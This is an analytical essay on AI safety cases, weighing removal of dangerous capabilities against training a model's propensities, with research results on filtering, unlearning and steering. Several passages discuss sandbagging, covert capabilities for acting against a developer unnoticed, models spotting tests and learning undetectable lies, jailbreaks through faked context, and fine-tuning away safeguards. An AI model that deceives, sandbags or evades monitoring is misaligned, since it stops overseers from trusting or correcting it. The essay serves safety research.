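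Other inability claims have weakened too. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). OpenAI lacked an upper bound on those capabilities and treated that as a reason to wait, though it hadn't necessarily found any. It has since released the model.

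Anthropic also has to argue that its models can't automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Recent models have passed the best human results on many of its automated tests, so it now relies more on how useful staff find the models and on measures of its own pace of research. In August it said that it had become less confident in this conclusion. METR, an outside evaluation group, had already criticised Anthropic's February 2026 case that the risk from such automation was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support that claim. Its main complaints included a lack of rigour in how Anthropic had interpreted its results.

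Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* also argues that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the skills they would need to act against their developer without being noticed. It lists as limitations that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes and that they could change suddenly with scale. A sudden change would undermine the proposal to catch sandbagging by testing models in small steps.

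### What novices managed with a model's help

A model's high score on biology questions doesn't show that a beginner using it could do the laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly divided 153 novices into a group that could use mid-2025 language models and a group that had only the internet, and gave both groups laboratory tasks modelled on the steps needed to build a virus. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

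This is some of the best evidence available about CB-1 because it measures what people achieve, rather than using exam questions as a proxy for skill. It suggests that a model can do very well on such questions without helping beginners much in the lab. A developer could reasonably use this evidence to argue that its automated tests overstate the danger.

But the trial only shows what happened under the conditions it tested. Combining results across tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that having a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore compatible with models slightly lowering the success rate or more than doubling it. A safety case would have to work from the upper end of that range. The participants were also novices using models from mid-2025, so the trial can't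 set a limit on what an experienced biologist could do with Mythos 5.2.

### A claim with limits

Developers can object that if "cannot" means that no one could ever get the behaviour by any means, they will never be able to prove it about a capable model. There are more possible prompts than anyone could test, and no one knows what methods people will invent next year.

The objection is right about absolute inability, but a safety case doesn't need to show that. The strong claim covers only the conditions that the threat model allows, and Clymer and colleagues ask for a sufficiently low probability of harm over a set period, not certainty. Similarly, a bridge can have a safe limit of 40 tonnes even though a much heavier load could break it. Goemans and colleagues also say their template doesn't guarantee safety and that some of its claims could turn out false. They value it because it makes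 the reasoning explicit enough for people to see where they disagree.

A claim of this kind is only as good as its stated limits, however. It needs to specify:

- who the attackers are, including their skills, money and time;
- what access they have, such as a chat window, a fine-tuning service or the weights;
- what else they can use, such as search engines, documents and other models;
- the task, and the score that would count as dangerous, fixed before anyone runs the test;
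- how much improvement in elicitation the argument allows for, and why;
- how confident the developer is, how long the claim lasts, and what would end it early.

A developer might replace "the model can't help anyone make a biological weapon" with "We are 95% confident that, until June 2027, nobody without training in biology can score above 50% on this test by using this model through our chat service with up to $10,000 of other tools. We will withdraw the claim if the weights leak or if a new method raises the scores of similar models by more than 25 points." Someone who disagrees with the more specific claim can say which part she doubts.

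Each limit also needs its own evidence. The sample claim leaves out people who have the weights, so the developer has to show that the weights are secure. The argument is then no longer a pure inability argument as Clymer and colleagues mean it, because they assume an unrestricted model. The claim that attackers will spend no more than $10,000 is a judgement about people, so no test of the model can support it.

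If the threat model includes people with the weights, the safety case has to cover retraining. It must show that the cheapest way to restore or teach the capability costs more than the attackers can afford. Comparing the treated model with an untaught one shows whether the capability has been removed, but that isn't enough. If a group could teach the skill to any similar model for $500, it makes little difference to the safety case that the treated model has no head start. If the weights are published, the developer also can't set an end date for the claim, because it can't recall the copies, and retraining them is likely to get cheaper as computing costs fall and methods improve.

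## Whether to target the capability or the propensity

If attackers can retrain a model, refusals won't delay them for long, so the developer has good reason to target the capability instead. But most people can't retrain the models they use, and removing a capability also takes it away from people who would use it well. For some kinds of harmful conduct, it isn't clear which capability the developer would remove.

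### The case for limiting the capability

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* that developers should treat limiting what a model can do as a separate goal. These limits are now mostly a by-product of alignment, the training meant to make a model follow people's intentions and values.

One argument starts from the fact that people's preferences depend on context. An explanation that suits a classroom may be unethical or illegal elsewhere, so a model that learns from those preferences also learns to consider who is asking and why.

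A model usually can't check what users tell it. Someone planning an attack can claim to be a teacher, and people have often got past refusals by presenting harmful requests as educational. The more a model's answers depend on context, the more an attacker gains by faking that context.

Siddiqui and colleagues add that some outputs, such as detailed operational guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, should be unavailable in any context. If no honest purpose could justify an output, the model doesn't need to consider the user's purpose, and the developer can set a hard limit.

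These premises support a rule without exceptions, but they don't show that the developer has to remove the capability. The developer could instead train the model to refuse such requests in every context, which would change only its propensity. The argument also needs the premise that people can get around this training. Siddiqui and colleagues supply it when they say that training on demonstrations and preferences mostly suppresses capabilities, which better elicitation can then bring out. The case for targeting the capability therefore depends on how strong the evidence is that refusals would fail against the attackers the developer expects.

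Some critics object that knowledge in a large model is too interconnected for anyone to remove the hazardous part without harming general reasoning. Supporters of removing dangerous capabilities reply that even imperfect removal makes a capability harder to recover, and that most realistic attackers have limited resources.

### Limits on the model and limits on the system

Their definition of capability control is much broader than removing a capability. It covers any change to the data, the training or the surrounding system that stops people from eliciting the capability, including filters on requests and replies. Filters limit only the system, and the model itself keeps the capability. That may be enough when customers can reach the model only through the filter, but not when someone has a copy of the weights.

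Some limits on the system are stricter than any that training can provide. In information-flow control, software labels each text an agent reads by how much to trust it, and each action by the texts that influenced it. Suppose a stranger emails an agent an instruction to transfer $5,000. The software labels the transfer "untrusted" and a fixed rule blocks it, even if the model follows the instruction. This can guarantee safety if the labels are right, but reliable labels are hard to get, and tracing each text's influence can take more computation than generating the reply.

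The wide definition weakens another of the paper's claims. Siddiqui and colleagues conjecture that capability control causes most of the "alignment tax", the performance that models lose through safety training, and they cite models that refuse harmless requests. But excessive refusal is a side effect of changing a propensity, and it counts as an effect of capability control only because their definition includes refusal training. It is therefore weak evidence about how much performance a model loses when a capability is removed.

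### The case for changing the propensity

Much dangerous knowledge also has good uses. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that the virology needed to develop a vaccine can also help someone make a pathogen. A model that has this knowledge but declines to misuse it can still help the vaccine developer.

Removing a capability can also damage related skills. When Rathi and Radford filtered medical text out of pretraining, their models became slightly worse at biology, though not at more distant subjects. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares three ways to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. A weak filter dropped only biology articles, and a strict one also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The third method confined most of what the model learned about biology to a reserved set of weights. For any given loss of other knowledge, it removed more biology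 than either filter, so better methods can reduce the damage.

A large model may also infer the filtered-out knowledge from the data that remains. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that people can also use filtering to suppress historical events or viewpoints they dislike. Someone who alters public data could even influence models that other developers train on it, without those developers knowing. Users of a filtered model may never find out that something was withheld, as they would if the model refused to answer.

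Other harmful conduct needs no special knowledge. To flatter someone, a model has to work out what she would like to hear, but it needs the same ability to give her bad news tactfully. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering worked on their biology questions because precise scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents, and that it has not worked reliably on toxic language because toxicity doesn't depend on such facts. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, see a similar pattern across several studies. Filtering seems to give lasting protection when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets simple propensities or niche scientific topics.

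### Keeping bad examples in the training data

Excluding bad examples can make a propensity harder to control later. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum full of abuse, up to 25% of the training data. They then reduced toxicity by steering, which means finding a direction in the model's internal activity that is associated with toxic text and pushing the activity away from it as the model writes.

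| Training data | Steering | Toxicity score (0–100) | Error in predicting ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 2.60 |
| 10% from 4chan | None | 49.50 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 2.63 |
| 10% from 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 2.88 |
| 10% from 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 3.23 |

The model trained partly on 4chan data started out more toxic, but weak steering made it much less toxic than the clean model, with almost no loss of general performance. Strong steering damaged its general performance more. Preference training with DPO also worked better on it, giving a toxicity score of 27.45, compared with 38.86 for the clean model. Steering became less effective again when more than 10% of the training data came from 4chan.

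Li and colleagues think the reason is that a model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. They define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, over all j ≠ i

Each v is a vector of length 1. Entanglement is 0 if the feature is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as one of them. In a toy network, a rare feature became less entangled as it appeared more often in the training data. If a model's training data contains little abuse, its direction for toxicity may overlap with, for example, its direction for informal speech, and steering the model away from toxicity would then damage its informal speech too.

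But the extra data helps only while the developer controls the model. Anyone who can turn off the steering gets a model that scores 49.50 instead of 41.40.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar effect for the conduct of AI systems. Models trained on accounts of AIs considering a harmful action and then rejecting it had better dispositions than models trained without such accounts.

For medical knowledge, Rathi and Radford found nearly the opposite. They replaced medical tokens with a placeholder in some models' pretraining data, then trained both these filtered models and unfiltered ones to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. A filtered model refused new medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered one, with no noticeable rise in other refusals. They suggest that the filtered model can easily distinguish medical terms because they are unfamiliar,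 whereas toxic text mostly uses familiar words. The filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would find it harder to make them refuse questions about one and answer questions about the other. Filtering whole documents instead of tokens made refusals much less selective.

### Different methods for knowledge and abuse

Hazardous knowledge and toxic language also seem to be represented differently inside a model. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, tried to unlearn each in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They adapted the unlearning method RMU for knowledge, but the same objective reduced toxicity by only 2–3%.

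They then trained probes to recognise toxic text at different layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical directions. So toxicity has no single direction that a developer can suppress throughout the model. Earlier research they cite suggests that factual knowledge has a more regular structure, and that post-training mostly leaves the places that store it unchanged.

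For toxicity, they therefore chose nine layers and trained each model to reduce

L = Σ (h_i · d_i)²

Here h_i is the model's internal state at layer i after reading a toxic text, and d_i is the toxicity direction that the probe found at that layer. The loss is zero when the state is at right angles to the toxicity direction in all nine layers. A second term preserved the model's behaviour on ordinary text. Training with both terms reduced toxicity by 6–24%, depending on the model.

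When the target was knowledge, the adapted method gave the best balance between forgetting and general knowledge in three of the models, but in Llama it reduced general knowledge to about the level of guessing. Atil and colleagues didn't retrain the models to test whether the knowledge or toxicity would return. Their results are therefore good evidence that knowledge and toxicity need different treatment, but not that either treatment removes anything.

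### Whether to unlearn a tendency

Some researchers hope to use unlearning to remove tendencies such as deceit and power-seeking before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model does, so it can't reinforce cheating if the model never tries to cheat.

In an online exchange about this idea, a critic asked why it calls for unlearning. The critic argued that whether a model tries to cheat is a matter of behaviour, not of information in its weights, so ordinary preference or refusal training might be enough. The reply was that such training would be enough if its effects lasted, but later training can disrupt the disposition and bring the unwanted behaviour back. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, also describes safety fine-tuning as fragile for this reason. The person proposing unlearning expected only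 to make the change survive attacks that take few resources, not to make relearning impossible.

The two approaches are closer than their names suggest. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning moves the weights in the direction

R · ∇log π(y|x)

where ∇log π(y|x) is the direction that raises the probability of output y to prompt x fastest, and R is the reward. If R is −1, the weights move in exactly the direction that gradient ascent would take to unlearn y. Unlearning a tendency can therefore amount to penalising it under another name.

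The critic also pointed out that a developer can penalise cheating, or make the model unlearn it, only when she recognises it. The model may therefore learn to cheat only where it is hard to spot. The critic would rather put the effort into looking harder for bad behaviour and designing training tasks that expose it. That seems the better use of effort, unless the effects of unlearning a tendency turn out to last much longer than those of penalising it.

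### Four situations

Which target is better depends largely on where the harm would come from and who controls the model:

| Situation | Targeting the capability | Targeting the propensity |
|---|---|---|
| A user of a hosted service | Jailbreaks gain little, but honest experts lose the capability too | Honest experts keep the capability, and filters back up the refusals |
| Someone holding the weights | Attackers have to pay to restore the capability | Attackers can train away the refusals and switch off the filters |
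| A model acting on its own | The model can't do the harm, but may lose skills its work needs | The model keeps its skills and is less inclined to misuse them |
| Accidental harm | The model may no longer recognise a danger | The model takes more care, if it knows enough to see the danger |

On a hosted service, the developer can correct mistakes. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which OpenAI reversed by returning to the previous version. A host can also give different users different capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues suggest pairing a filtered model with a database of sensitive knowledge that only trusted users can search. Rathi and Radford suggest a filtered model for the public and a fully capable one for vetted users. They expect the developer can train the missing knowledge into the filtered model without starting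 again.

Once the weights are public, the developer loses these options. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, and people had already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for assessing the worst case under malicious fine-tuning. A trained propensity still matters for people who run the model unmodified, but it does little against deliberate misuse. Siddiqui and colleagues consider controlling the training data the most robust defence, although enough further training can overcome that too.

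When a model acts on its own, its propensity matters most, because the model itself starts the harm and usually needs the relevant skill for its job. An agent that looks after servers, for example, must be able to delete files. Better models don't reliably have better propensities. In their test of forbidden tools, Sehwag and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general quality and their safety. Some capabilities may still be worth withholding. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering text about how developers test and monitor models out of training data, which could make scheming harder without affecting most ordinary work.

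Greater capability can increase accidental harm. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) examines agents that operate phones and separates safe choices from failures to do anything relevant. On 102 of the clearer decisions, three leading models failed to act in 37–44% of cases. When they did act, they chose safely 82–89% of the time. An agent that fails to act in 40% of cases and chooses safely in 85% of the rest causes harm in 9% of all cases. If it became able to act every time but was no more careful, that would rise to 15%, because its incompetence had been preventing some of the harm.

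But removing knowledge to keep an agent incompetent would be a poor solution. Without knowledge of the toxic gas that bleach and ammonia produce, a model can't warn someone about to mix them.

### How access changes the choice

Suppose a developer has to choose between two versions of a biology model. It would train the first to refuse dangerous requests and add filters if it hosts the model. It would leave the dangerous material out of the second version's pretraining data.

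The numbers in this example are invented. Each year, 100 people try to misuse the model, and experts ask it 20,000 legitimate questions in the affected area. Failing to answer a legitimate question counts as 1 point of harm, and a successful misuse counts as 1,000.

| Access | Version | Expected misuses | Legitimate questions lost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | Refusals and filters | 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
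| Hosted | Filtered pretraining | 0.5 | 8,000 | 8,500 |
| Published weights | Refusals | 90 | 1,000 | 91,000 |
| Published weights | Filtered pretraining | 10 | 8,000 | 18,000 |

With these numbers, the developer should target the propensity if it hosts the model and the capability if it publishes the weights. Publishing the weights changes the answer because 90 attackers can then train away the refusals, while only 10 can restore the missing knowledge.

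The choice also depends on how severe the harm is. If each misuse does H points of harm, the hosted model loses H + 1,000 points without filtering and 0.5H + 8,000 with it, so filtering is better when H is above 14,000. With published weights, the threshold is about 88. For a harm as bad as a pandemic, a developer could reasonably remove the knowledge even from a hosted model.

The answer also depends on how hard it is to restore the removed knowledge. If good training data were easy to find and 85 attackers could restore it, filtering would lose 93,000 points with published weights, slightly more than refusals. The developer would then do better to keep the weights private. On the hosted service, a programme for vetted experts might recover three quarters of the lost questions. If the programme led to no extra misuse, filtering would lose only 2,500 points, close to the 2,000 for refusals.

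### What removal would mean for four behaviours

Removing pathogen knowledge would leave a model knowing no more of the specific facts and methods for making a biological weapon than a similar model that had never seen them. The goal is coherent because a developer can list many of those facts and find the documents that contain them. They are still hard to separate cleanly from useful virology, and a user can supply missing facts in the prompt. But the harm could be extreme, so this is the clearest case for targeting the capability, with refusals as a second safeguard.

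Software exploitation is harder to separate from useful skills. Removing it completely would require a model that can write and repair code but can't find flaws or turn them into attacks. That goal is barely coherent for a strong programming model, since repairing code includes finding its flaws. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic didn't train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and its hacking skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Filtering out documents about hacking might therefore leave much of the skill in place. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without harming defence.

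A developer can still aim for a partial reduction in capability, for example in a model's skill at building working attacks from known flaws. While training Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, Anthropic experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. It also added safeguards that block high-risk requests and invited security professionals to apply to a verification programme. This approach targets both capability and propensity. It suits a hosted model better than one with published weights, where only the reduction in skill would remain.

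To make a model unable to write abuse, a developer would have to take away ordinary words or the ability to combine them. The model would also be less able to recognise abuse, translate it or help a moderator decide what to delete. So reducing the propensity makes sense here, but removing the capability makes little sense. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found that further training made models less likely to produce toxic text unprompted, though prompts could still draw it out. People with the weights can get abuse from almost any capable model, but they can also write insults themselves, so each misuse usually adds little harm.

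A model needs the same skills to teach, write fiction or explain a scam to its victim as it would to deceive. Removing those skills would ruin the model, so the coherent goal is a model that can deceive but very rarely does so against the wishes of its users or developer. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) treats honesty as a propensity and looks for outputs that contradict the model's knowledge. Anthropic likewise reports how often Opus 4.7 behaves deceptively.

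A low measured rate of lying is hard to trust if the model can recognise the test. Penalising the lies that developers catch may also teach the model to tell only lies they would miss. Withholding information about how developers monitor the model could make some lies less likely to succeed, but it wouldn't make the model less inclined to lie.
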